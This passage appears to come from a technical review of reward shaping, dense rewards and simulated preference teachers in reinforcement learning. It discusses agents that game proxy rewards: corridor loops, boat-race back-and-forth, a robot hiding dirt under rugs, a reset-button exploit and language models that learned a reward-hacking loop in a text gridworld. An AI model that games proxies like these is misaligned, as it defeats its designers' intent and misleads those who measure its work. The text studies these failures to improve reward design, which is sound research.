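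Potential-based shaping with the distance potential and a discount of 0.9 fails at the same length, although it provably leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. The direct walk earns 1.2 + 1.1 + 1.0 + 1 = 4.3. The looping agent collects 2.3 on its way to cell 4, and each trip back and forth adds −0.8 + 1.1 = 0.3. After seven trips, at 16 steps, it has 4.4.

| Teacher's reward | Walk to the goal | Loop, 14 steps | Loop, 16 steps | Loop, 30 steps |
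|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.2 per step right | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Distance potential, discount 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Distance potential, discount 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For a segment that visits states s₀ to s_N, the undiscounted total of the shaping terms is

Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_N)].

With a discount of 0.9, the last part adds a tenth of the remaining distance at every step, so staying away from the goal slowly accumulates reward. With a discount of 1, that part is zero, so the total depends only on where the clip starts and ends, and looping never scores higher than walking directly to the goal.

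However, a shaping discount of 1 no longer matches the agent's 0.9, so the proof that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply to an agent trained on the recovered reward. In the corridor this is harmless, because finishing is worth 3.52 to the agent and looping is worth 1.47. In another environment, the designer would have to check whether the mismatch changes the best policy.

Another option is to discount the teacher's totals from the start of the clip, as the agent does. In the corridor, finishing then always wins. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, label segments of up to 50 steps this way, using the discount of the agents that produced them. But they fit their reward model to these discounted choices using undiscounted sums of its predictions. In their driving tasks, the discount is 0.8, so a reward 20 steps into a clip counts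 for about 1% of its value.

The Myopic teacher makes the problem worse because it weights the end of a clip most, whereas the agent's discount weights the beginning most. With the bonus of 0.2, the teacher prefers looping from 10 steps on.

These reversals can occur only when clips run past the end of an episode or when whole episodes of different lengths are compared. Lee and colleagues compare only clips of equal length, 50 steps for the walkers and 25 for the arm. If episodes end at the goal, the experimenter must decide whether to pad short clips with zeros, leave them out, or compare clips of unequal length. Leaving them out could remove most of the successes from the data.

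### Clips that start in different places

Two clips usually begin in different states. Christiano and colleagues couldn't reset the environment to a chosen state, and they note that the different starting states make comparisons harder to interpret. In the corridor with the distance potential and a discount of 1, an agent that walks from cell 0 to cell 3 earns 3 for its progress. An agent that steps from cell 4 into the goal earns 1 for progress and 1 for finishing. The teacher therefore prefers the first clip, even though only the second completes the task.

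This label is correct under the teacher's reward, and a model that recovered that reward exactly would rank policies correctly. The recovered reward would give 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and an extra 1 at the goal, and the best policy would still go straight there. The same is true of the 16-step loop with the bonus of 0.2. But the model only has to reproduce the labels, and different rewards can produce the same labels, so it could learn a reward that ranks policies incorrectly.

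Suppose the teacher compares clips of three steps and always prefers the one with the larger total reward. If b is the bonus for a step right, a clip that doesn't reach the goal is worth at most 3b, and a clip that does is worth at least 1 + b. As long as b is below 0.5, the teacher prefers every clip that reaches the goal to every clip that doesn't, and within each group it prefers the clip with more steps right. The labels are therefore identical for b = 0.2 and b = 0.4, and no number of them can distinguish the two rewards. But at a discount of 0.9, looping becomes the best policy once b exceeds 0.268, so the agent should finish when b = 0.2 and loop when b = 0.4.

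Longer clips narrow the range of bonuses that give the same labels. In a six-step clip, an agent can take five steps right without finishing, which is worth 2.0 with b = 0.4 and 1.0 with b = 0.2. Taking one step into the goal is worth 1.4 and 1.2, respectively. The label therefore favors the clip that doesn't finish when b = 0.4 and the clip that reaches the goal when b = 0.2.

A noisy teacher provides information about the size of the bonus that a perfect one doesn't. Stoc prefers one extra step right 55% of the time with b = 0.2 and 60% with b = 0.4, so its choices reveal the bonus in principle. Telling 55% from 60% takes several hundred comparisons of the same kind, and the model must also assume the right amount of noise. With a perfect teacher, the sizes of the rewards the model learns depend on the network, the regularisation and the mix of clips. Lee and colleagues, for instance, limit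 each of the model's rewards to between −1 and 1.

### Labels from a sparse reward

A teacher that compares segments by sparse reward can't prefer looping to finishing, but its comparisons often end in ties. If 2% of segments contain a success, the chance that exactly one segment in a random pair does is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%. Only those comparisons give information about the task, because both totals are zero in nearly all the others.

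The labels for the other 961 pairs depend on how the code handles ties. Lee and colleagues' basic rule labels a pair (1, 0) if the first total is larger and (0, 1) otherwise, so the second clip wins every tie. If the order of the clips is random, this adds noise, and even a perfect reward model would agree with only about 52% of the labels. If the code always puts the newer clip second, the model learns to prefer newer behaviour, whatever it is. Labelling ties as indifferent, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids both problems and trains the model to value the two clips equally.

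The thresholds in B-Pref don't reliably solve this. Until the agent first succeeds, its average return is zero, and so are the thresholds. The Equal teacher declares a tie only when two totals differ by less than the threshold, so it chooses randomly between two zero totals. A small fixed threshold would work better here.

In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label directly. One of their baselines is PrefPPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that trains the agent with PPO. They ran it on nine simulated robot and control tasks, once with labels from the tasks' own dense rewards and once with labels from what they call sparse rewards, which they also use for scoring. All runs solved the two easiest tasks. The table gives PrefPPO's scores on the other seven after 15,000 comparisons, where higher is better. The last column gives the best scores of their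 own method.

| Task and metric | Dense labels | "Sparse" labels | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: minus distance to target | −0.250 | −1.322 | −0.0195 |
| Anymal: minus error in velocity | −1.357 | −1.611 | −0.007 |
| Ant: distance gained | 4.626 | 3.694 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid: distance gained | 1.317 | 1.867 | 9.227 |
| FrankaCabinet: 1 if the door is open | 0.0399 | 0.0066 | 0.9999 |
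| ShadowHand: successes in a row | 0.0468 | 0.0543 | 13.231 |
| AllegroHand: successes in a row | 0.0157 | 0.1002 | 25.030 |

Yu and colleagues call the results similar. Dense labels did better on four tasks and sparse labels on three, but most of these differences mean little. On the last three tasks, both versions failed almost completely, so the gap between them hardly matters. Each score is also the best of five runs, which makes it sensitive to luck. With dense labels, for example, the score on FrankaCabinet was 0.32 after 1,500 comparisons and 0.04 after 15,000.

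The comparison also provides little evidence about sparse rewards, because four of the seven metrics are not sparse. Distance to a target, velocity error and distance gained all give information at every step, so on these tasks the experiment compares a dense reward with many terms to a dense reward with one. Only the cabinet and the two hands have a metric that depends on success, and both kinds of label failed on those tasks.

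The clearest difference is on Quadcopter, where the drone has to fly to a point and hover. With dense labels, the score improved steadily from −1.07 after 49 comparisons to −0.25 after 15,000. With distance labels, it stayed near −1.3. One possible cause is that Yu and colleagues compare whole episodes, because their episodes vary in length. If the teacher sums the negative distance at each step, a drone that crashes after 30 steps at a distance of 2 totals −60, while one that hovers for 500 steps at a distance of 0.5 totals −250. The teacher would then prefer the crash, and more labels would not help.

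The paper's own method, in-context preference learning, needs just 49 comparisons from a teacher that uses only the scoring metric. A language model writes six reward functions as code, and the program trains an agent on each. The teacher picks the best and worst of the six agents, and the language model uses these choices to write six new functions. After five rounds, the method picks the best agent overall. Sparse feedback is much more useful here because two trained agents rarely have the same average score, while two short clips often have the same score. The dense guidance comes from the language model, which reached 9.35 on Ant without any feedback and 12.04 with it.

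### Labels based on regret

Another kind of teacher judges how much the agent lost by not acting optimally. Metz and colleagues explored this as an alternative to adding up rewards. Their teacher uses a value function V, which estimates the return that an expert agent would get from each state. For a segment of H steps, the teacher calculates

gap = V(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV(s_H)).

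The optimality gap is what the expert would have earned from the start of the segment, minus the sum of what the agent earned and what the expert could still earn from where the agent stopped. If the expert is optimal and the task has a fixed length, the gap equals the expected regret, the reward lost to suboptimal actions.

With only the sparse reward, the optimal values in the corridor are 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 4. Walking from cell 0 to cell 3 and stepping from cell 4 into the goal both have a gap of 0 because neither agent made a mistake. The teacher therefore rates the two clips equal, whereas the shaped reward gave a higher score to the one that didn't finish. Looping for 16 steps from cell 2 has a gap of 0.81 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.62, while the direct walk has a gap of 0. The teacher prefers finishing at any clip length and needs no hand-written dense reward.

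If potential-based shaping uses V as the potential, each step's shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), and the discounted shaped rewards of a segment add up to exactly minus its optimality gap. When the expert is optimal and the environment is deterministic, the shaped reward is the action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. As noted earlier, no step in the corridor earns more than 0 with this shaping, so even a teacher that doesn't discount ranks looping below finishing.

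Regret labels require solving the task first. That is acceptable in a simulation, where the teacher may know more than the agent, but V is an estimate from a trained agent, and its errors become errors in the labels. Metz and colleagues found that some of their experts overestimated or underestimated returns, so they averaged the estimates of four experts. In robot tasks with no natural end, V is often nearly the same at both ends of a segment, unless the robot falls. When it is, regret ranks segments almost exactly as total reward does.

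They expected regret labels to help most where rewards are sparse, as in many Atari games, because few segments contain any reward. But their main experiments used labels from the environment's own reward, so those experiments give no evidence on whether agents learn better from regret labels.

### What people reward

Dense labels can imitate human feedback because people judge more than whether the agent finished. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was "standing upright", and the agent learned significantly better from these labels than from synthetic ones. The task's own reward already included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, a racing game in which random exploration rarely gets the car past others, people tended to reward any progress towards passing. Their labels led to better play than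 training the same kind of algorithm directly on the game's score.

Human labels help in this way only on some tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels on games where the agent also learned from recorded human play. They found that human labels did better only on Beamrider, and they think implicit shaping is probably the reason. Human labels did about as well as synthetic ones in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

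People can also reward an attempt that fails. Yu and colleagues asked a volunteer to guide a simulated humanoid towards jumping like a person. Early on, many agents got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. The volunteer preferred a clip in which the humanoid seemed to try to jump with both legs but never left the ground. A teacher that checked only whether the humanoid left the ground would have made the opposite choice. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the result to one produced without any feedback. This shows that the feedback helped, but not that it was better than feedback based on height, which the comparison didn't include.

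Rewarding progress also carries the same risk as a hand-written bonus. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that when only the final state matters, a person who gives rewards step by step would have to make the total the same for every path. Potential-based shaping does this automatically, but a person would have to keep track of an enormous amount of information to do it. They also cite a 2006 study by Charles Isbell and colleagues in which people gave more positive than negative rewards.

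In the corridor, suppose a person gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, and reaching the goal still gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 3.52 and looping is worth 3.61. Looping is worth more because the penalty for a step left is too small to cancel the reward for a step right. Asking the person to compare two clips reduces this problem, because someone who would rate both generously still has to pick one.

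An experiment with live human reward shows how such feedback can do damage later. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, used TAMER, which learns to predict a person's approval of each action. They combined the predicted approval with the ordinary reward of −1 per step in two ways. One added it to the reward, so the agent also tried to maximise future approval, while the other used it only to influence the choice of the next action. Two of the researchers gave feedback for 10 of the 500 episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes.

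Both versions improved the agent at first. When the prediction was part of the reward, performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the end of training and took about 100 more to recover. Knox and colleagues point to the learning algorithm, which had been including the predicted approval in its estimates of long-term return. The version in which the prediction only influenced the next action consistently beat the agent that learned without human help. This suggests that a person's approval is a judgement about the action just taken, and that adding it up over time can give it a meaning the person never intended. The experiment shows that treating approval as a reward can cause a failure that appears after the person has left, but it doesn't show that the car was looping to collect approval.

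Simulated teachers can also be too narrow. Cederborg and colleagues built one from a policy that always won at a small version of Pac-Man, and it approved an action only if that policy would have chosen it. It therefore marked down moves that were part of other winning strategies. The researchers also had 26 people judge the same recorded games. Averaged over 1,000 games, agents that used the people's feedback scored 462 on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 for agents that used the simulated teacher's feedback and 426 and 354 for agents without a teacher.

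When the researchers told people that the agent would take silence as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher.

People also make errors that random flips don't reproduce. One volunteer in Yu and colleagues' study, asked to choose the fastest of six running humanoids, correctly ruled out two that mostly spun on the spot and two that were slower, but then picked a runner with a score of 4.5 over one with 5.9 because the two were running in slightly different directions. The Mistake teacher would be just as likely to choose a spinning humanoid over a running one as to make this error. Stoc comes closer, since it errs mostly on close calls, but it can't make errors that depend on direction. As noted earlier, such content-dependent mistakes are hard to filter out, so a method that works well with B-Pref's noisy teachers may still have trouble with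 people.

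## What happens in grid worlds

A grid world is a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. It often has so few states that a program can compute the best policy for a reward exactly, which helps to show whether a failure comes from the reward or from the learning. Most grid-world experiments with dense rewards train agents directly on the reward, without a simulated teacher. They provide no evidence about labels or reward models, but they do show which faults would remain with a perfect teacher, because a reward model that recovered the dense reward exactly would have the same faults.

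### When cheating earns as much as success

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test environments in which the agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. In the boat race, the agent moves on a ring of eight cells around a wall, and four of the cells carry arrows pointing clockwise. The agent gains 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow and loses 1 on every step, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The designers want the agent to do laps, so the hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise ones.

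An agent doing laps enters an arrow cell on every second step, so its rewards alternate between +2 and −1 and add up to 50 over an episode. An agent that repeatedly steps onto one arrow cell and back off gets the same rewards without completing a lap. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to collect a high visible reward by moving back and forth.

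The two behaviours produce identical reward sequences, so neither changing the discount nor using a teacher that relies on this reward would separate them. B-Pref's Oracle would compute equal totals for a clip of each, at any clip length.

Leike and colleagues point out that the reward is not potential-based. As in the corridor, the agent gets a reward for a move and no penalty for undoing it. Potential-based shaping would remove the gain from moving back and forth, but it could not reward laps either. With a discount of 1, the shaping terms add up to zero over a full lap because the agent ends where it started, so the reward for laps has to come from the true objective.

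*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reran the boat race using small networks trained with PPO and showed that the reward causes the exploit. Networks trained on the hidden score behaved well, while one trained only on the visible reward found the exploit by itself.

Language models can fall into the same loop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward in a text version of the boat race. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22, but their hidden score was near 0. Steady laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models find the loop immediately and never try a lap.

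Exploration can't be the whole explanation. The episodes last 50 steps, so laps and the loop both earn at most 25 in visible reward, and a model that tried a lap would gain nothing by it. One larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did laps without any training on the task, with a hidden score of 48.4 and a visible reward of 24.1. Since the reward did not favour laps, they must have come from its existing assumptions about the track.

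In Osei's cleaning world, cheating also earns about as much as success, because the sensor counts dirt under a rug as clean. The robot has 40 steps on a 5-by-5 board to deal with four pieces of dirt, and it can carry only one piece to the bin at a time. Before training an agent, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The cheating policy, which covered any dirt it stood on, scored 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on true cleaning. The honest policy, which carried dirt to the bin, scored 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 on true cleaning.

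The two policies therefore scored almost equally on the sensor. Potential-based shaping could not change this, and the trained agent also learned to cheat. The failure came from the choice of proxy. A simulated teacher that used this sensor would prefer a clip of the robot covering two pieces of dirt to a clip of it picking up one piece and taking it to the bin. A person would probably prefer the clip where the robot uses the bin.

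### Paying the robot not to cheat

Osei's remedy is a penalty based on an exact accounting identity. The cost of an episode is the number of pieces the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Over any episode,

gain on the sensor = pieces delivered + cost.

The identity holds because it holds for each piece of dirt separately:

| What happens to a piece of dirt | Sensor gain | Delivered | Cost |
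|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot still has it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Osei trained a second agent on the sensor gain minus twice the cost, with the same shaping. By the identity, the gain minus twice the cost equals the number of deliveries minus the cost. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, it would equal the number of deliveries exactly. The penalty therefore gives the agent the true objective in another form. To apply it, the training program has to detect every rug and every undelivered piece, which the sensor can't do. A designer who could detect these could probably reward deliveries directly.

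The agent with the penalty used no rugs and delivered 2 of the 4 pieces, compared with none for the original agent. Both scored 23 on the sensor. Besides adding the penalty, Osei added 20 episodes of demonstrations by the honest policy, which made up half of every training batch, and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true score fell back towards that of the original agent. The penalty alone was evidently not enough, because random exploration rarely produces the full sequence of finding dirt, picking it up, reaching the bin and emptying the vacuum.

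Both agents were trained and tested on a single layout, so the experiment doesn't show that the remedy works on others. Some of the reported results also conflict. The penalised agent had a cost of 1 and used no rugs, so by the identity it must have finished with dirt still on board, although Osei describes its policy as free of this fault. The reported sensor gains, 2 for the original agent and 3 for the penalised one, are inconsistent with both ending at 23 on the same layout.

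Discounting may explain why the robot kept a piece of dirt. The identity applies to undiscounted totals, but the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. A penalty of 2 on the fortieth step therefore lowers the return from the first step by only about 0.27, so the agent has little incentive early on to avoid still carrying dirt at the end.

### Shaping that helps on one puzzle and hurts on another

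Wang and colleagues studied rewards that were meant to work, unlike those in the boat race and the cleaning world, where the designers built in the fault on purpose. Their tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of grid puzzles in which the agent sees only the 7-by-7 area in front of it. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write a shaped reward for each puzzle, trained PPO agents for 3,000 episodes, and measured the success rate over the last 100. Each figure below averages ten runs. The "one-shot" column gives results for rewards the model wrote in a single attempt.

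| Puzzle | No shaping | One-shot | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 18.9% |

On three further puzzles, no agent reached an 8% success rate. Across all nine, the one-shot rewards lowered the success rate only on the three where agents without shaping did best. Shaping had the most potential to help where the agent rarely reached the goal without it. In FourRooms, the hand-made reward also lowered the success rate, and the drop was large compared with the variation between runs.

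One of the generated rewards for DoorKey-8×8 gave +0.02 for every forward step. The agent trained on it earned a high shaped reward by walking in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes, because the bonus was too large relative to the goal reward. With the experiment's discount of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on every step adds up to 2, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that spends one step in three turning still collects about 1.33. In the corridor with the same discount, looping became the better policy at a bonus of about 0.021.

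Here the shaped reward itself failed, because its best policy was not to finish. A perfect teacher would make matters worse by preferring clips with more forward steps, even if they led nowhere. Some other generated rewards failed for simpler reasons, such as using the wrong number for an action. The model stopped making these errors when the prompt fully described the interface.

For LavaGap and FourRooms, the cause is harder to identify. A low success rate after 3,000 episodes could mean that the best policy under the shaped reward is wrong for the task, or only that the shaped reward slowed learning. Computing that policy would distinguish between these explanations.

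More training did not make the poor rewards work. With 4,500 episodes, the one-shot agents reached 57.9% success on DoorKey-8×8, and agents without shaping reached 4.7%. The 57.9% average is misleading because most of the rewards either worked or failed completely. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated rewards with five random seeds each, and attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward (95% interval: 66% to 100%). Testing one reward with many seeds is therefore a poor way to measure how well a method writes rewards. On KeyCorridor, the reward accounted for only about half of the variation, and that estimate is very uncertain.

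All of these agents used PPO, so the results may not hold for other algorithms.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Researchers usually design a dense reward by trial and error, changing it until their agent does well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how this affects the reward. Their task, Hungry–Thirsty, is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

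A reward in this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of values, and ranked them by how well the agents did on the true objective during training. They repeated this with other settings and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

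Knowing which rewards worked well with one discount or learning rate was almost no help in predicting which would work well with another. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12 when the discount changed and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. The reward that gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise kept the agent fed for roughly 43 to 51 steps per episode with a discount of 0.8, but only about 2 to 10 with a discount of 0.99.

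Two things weaken this result. Changing the discount can change which policy is best, so part of the difference may come from a change in the objective and not from the learner. The test with different learning rates avoids that problem. Each score also averages only ten agents, so chance would lower the correlation even between two runs with identical settings.

Different algorithms also did best with different rewards. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by human experts, and the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward kept agents fed for about 46 steps per episode with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and for practically none with A2C. They had picked this example because the gap was large. When they repeated the test with 30 agents per algorithm, the gap shrank but was still clear, with 90% bounds of 19 to 37 steps for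 DDQN and at most 12 for A2C. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse true objective.

The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to train the best agent they could, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

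Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each of these rewards and checked whether it did as well on the true objective as the best policy for the sparse reward. For 53% of the participants, it did worse with at least one placement of the food and water. Most of those participants' rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

One participant gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for only one of the two, and 1 for neither. Ignoring discounting, a hungry agent that stays at the water and drinks earns 0.5 per step. A trip to the food earns the same on the way out, an extra 0.5 for each step spent eating, and 0.55 less for each thirsty step on the way back. Thirst returns after ten steps on average. If the food is three steps away, the average trip gains about 3.6 and loses about 1.5. If it is nine steps away, the agent becomes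 thirsty before arriving on 61% of trips, and the average trip gains about 1.9 and loses about 3.4, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

During the session, the same participant said it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would keep collecting it at the water instead of looking for food. Only about 30% of participants mentioned that rewards could accumulate like this. Most (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself, which Booth and colleagues consider the main cause of the invalid rewards. This problem resembles the one with human approval in Mountain Car. A simulated teacher also adds up such judgements when it totals the reward over a clip.

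The experts also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an abandoned reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. One person replaced a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with one that kept it fed for 0.2.

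The threshold for a clear difference was only four steps per 200-step episode, and a participant's final choice had to hold up with three algorithms they may never have used. The 68% figure therefore shows that the rewards often failed to transfer, but not that participants chose badly for their own setup. In these cases, the link between the reward and the learner failed. Comparing two algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them is likely to favour that one.

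### Rewards chosen by search

A search program can avoid some of these human errors by trying many rewards and keeping the one whose agents succeed most often. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this in MiniGrid. Each candidate reward combines four "needs", which the agent relieves by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door or box. Each need h starts at 0.5, with 0 meaning fully satisfied. The agent's drive is

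V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²,

where the weights w are part of what the program searches over. The agent receives any fall in V as extra reward, on top of the reward for solving the puzzle. Because V can't fall below zero when all the weights are positive, the total extra reward in an episode can't exceed its starting value.

Two search methods tried 120 candidates each on two puzzles, DoorKey-8×8 and UnlockPickup. One picked candidates at random, and the other, CMA-ES, concentrated on the region where earlier candidates had done well. The score was the success rate averaged over the whole of training, so faster learning gave a higher score. The winning candidates were then tested in 20 new training runs on each of these puzzles and on a third, KeyCorridorS3R2, that the search had not used.

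| Extra reward | DoorKey-8×8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Random search's winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| CMA-ES's winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Earlier hand-designed reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The evidence for transfer comes from a single unseen puzzle, where the CMA-ES reward beat both the novelty bonus and no bonus by a wide margin. But it led to reliable solutions in only 4 of 20 runs, while a hand-designed reward from Metoyer's earlier work did so in all 20. The hand-designed reward had an advantage on this puzzle because it responded specifically to picking up a key and opening the locked door.

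The search overstated the scores of the three best CMA-ES candidates, which fell from 0.68–0.71 during the search to 0.50–0.60 on fresh seeds. The three best random candidates rose from 0.51–0.61 to 0.62–0.63, overtaking the CMA-ES group. Each search score came from only three runs per puzzle, so a candidate could score well by luck. Metoyer notes that this explains the fall but not the rise, and that the new seeds may have been easier for some rewards than for others. Experimenters should test a chosen reward on new seeds before reporting its score.

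Metoyer then retrained agents on the CMA-ES reward in DoorKey-8×8, adding a free action that sets all four needs to zero. The learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached in separate runs without any extra reward. Four of the 20 runs solved the puzzle, down from all 20.

The starting drive is 0.64. Picking up the first object earns a reward of about 0.16, the first drop 0.24 and the first door 0.10, and once met, those three needs do not return during the episode. Pressing reset, the new action, on the first step gives the agent the whole 0.64 at once. After that, the key and the door give no extra reward, so the agent has lost the guidance that made the puzzle learnable.

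Solving the puzzle is still the best policy, since an agent can press reset once and then collect the reward for the goal as well. The problem is that the agents did not learn this policy. In the last tenth of training, their choices were still close to random overall, and they pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. A teacher that labelled clips with this reward would add a second problem, because it would rank a clip with one press above a clip in which the agent picks up the key and unlocks the door.

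The search could not have ruled out this failure, because the reset action did not exist during the search. Metoyer recommends that the environments used for selection include the exploits one can anticipate. The earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), found the same failure with a hand-designed reward whose total was also capped. Its agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy in every setting the paper checked. A modest penalty for resetting was enough to get the agents to solve the task again.

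## What happens in control tasks

In a control task, an agent moves a robot arm, a walking robot or a car by sending it commands many times a second. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program can't list every state and compute the best policy the way it can in a small grid world. Designers therefore have to work out what a dense reward favours from its formula or from the behaviour of trained agents.

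### How designers build a control reward

Most dense control rewards are weighted sums. *Humanoid-Gym* (2024), a system for training walking robots in simulation, uses the reward

r = μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + μ₃r₃ + …

at each time step, where each r is a separate term and each μ is its weight. Some terms reward the robot for moving at the commanded velocity and others for a steady gait. The rest regularise the movement, which usually means penalising effort and sudden changes. A reward for a robot arm typically starts with a penalty for the distance between the hand and the object.

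*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes how designers build a reward from several weighted terms. They start with a simple reward, such as distance travelled, train an agent and watch it. A simulated humanoid might cover the distance while flailing its arms, or by rolling on the ground. The designers then add a term for energy use or an upright torso, or change the weights, and train again until the agent behaves well.

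The weights also determine how much of one term an agent can trade for another. An agent can accept a worse posture to gain speed whenever that raises the total, whereas a success rate allows no such trade. Faust and her colleagues used a search program to adjust the weights for a humanoid that has to stand up. When the program selected for the task's standard summed reward, the best humanoid repeatedly jumped and fell. When it selected for height reached, the humanoid rose steadily, though only to just above kneeling.

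The choice of reward terms matters on real robots too. Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* that recent controllers for humanoid robots differ mainly in their reward functions, and that earlier work had no systematic way to compare them.

### A robot that creeps when it should stand

One common term can make a robot drift. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall, to follow velocity commands. The tracking term was

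exp(−(c − v)²/σ²),

where c is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed and σ, here 0.5 m/s, sets how quickly the reward falls as the two move apart. The term equals 1 when the speeds match. When the command is to stand still, a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still earns exp(−0.16) = 0.85, and one drifting at 0.05 m/s earns 0.99. The trained robot crept forward on every command to stand.

A short proof explains why. Let g(v) stand for every other effect of drifting on the return, for instance that stepping slightly forward makes balancing easier. The robot then maximises

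f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v).

The slope of the tracking term is −(2v/σ²)exp(−v²/σ²), which is zero at v = 0. The slope of f at a standstill is therefore g′(0). If a little drift helps at all, g′(0) is positive, so f increases as the robot starts to move, and standing still is not the best choice.

Bora's remedy was a linear penalty, −λ|v|, that applies only when the command is to stand. Its slope does not vanish near zero. Just to the right of v = 0, the total reward now has slope g′(0) − λ, which is negative whenever λ is larger than g′(0), so standing still becomes at least a local maximum. With a penalty weight of 1.5, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. Bora does not report the drift speed before the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

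The proof shows that the robot will drift, but not how fast. For a weak incentive, the speed that maximizes reward is roughly g′(0)σ²/2, or g′(0)/8 when σ is 0.5. A drift of 0.2 m/s requires an incentive of about 1.4 units of reward per m/s, which is large compared with a tracking term that never exceeds 1. Halving σ would cut a small drift to about a quarter of its size. But a narrow tracking term gives almost no signal to a robot far from the commanded speed, which brings back the problem of sparse rewards.

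A simulated teacher could miss the drift. If tracking were the only reward term and the robot already followed commands well, B-Pref's Equal teacher would label standing still and drifting at up to about 0.16 m/s as equally good.

### A joint that no term covers

The same robot has a waist joint that turns its upper body. For training on rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on this joint, following a configuration for a different robot that turns at the hips. The new policy held the waist at its 45° limit on every step. Its logged reward was higher than the corrected policy's (27.4 against 25.7), and its logged fall rate was lower (2.8% against 5.3%).

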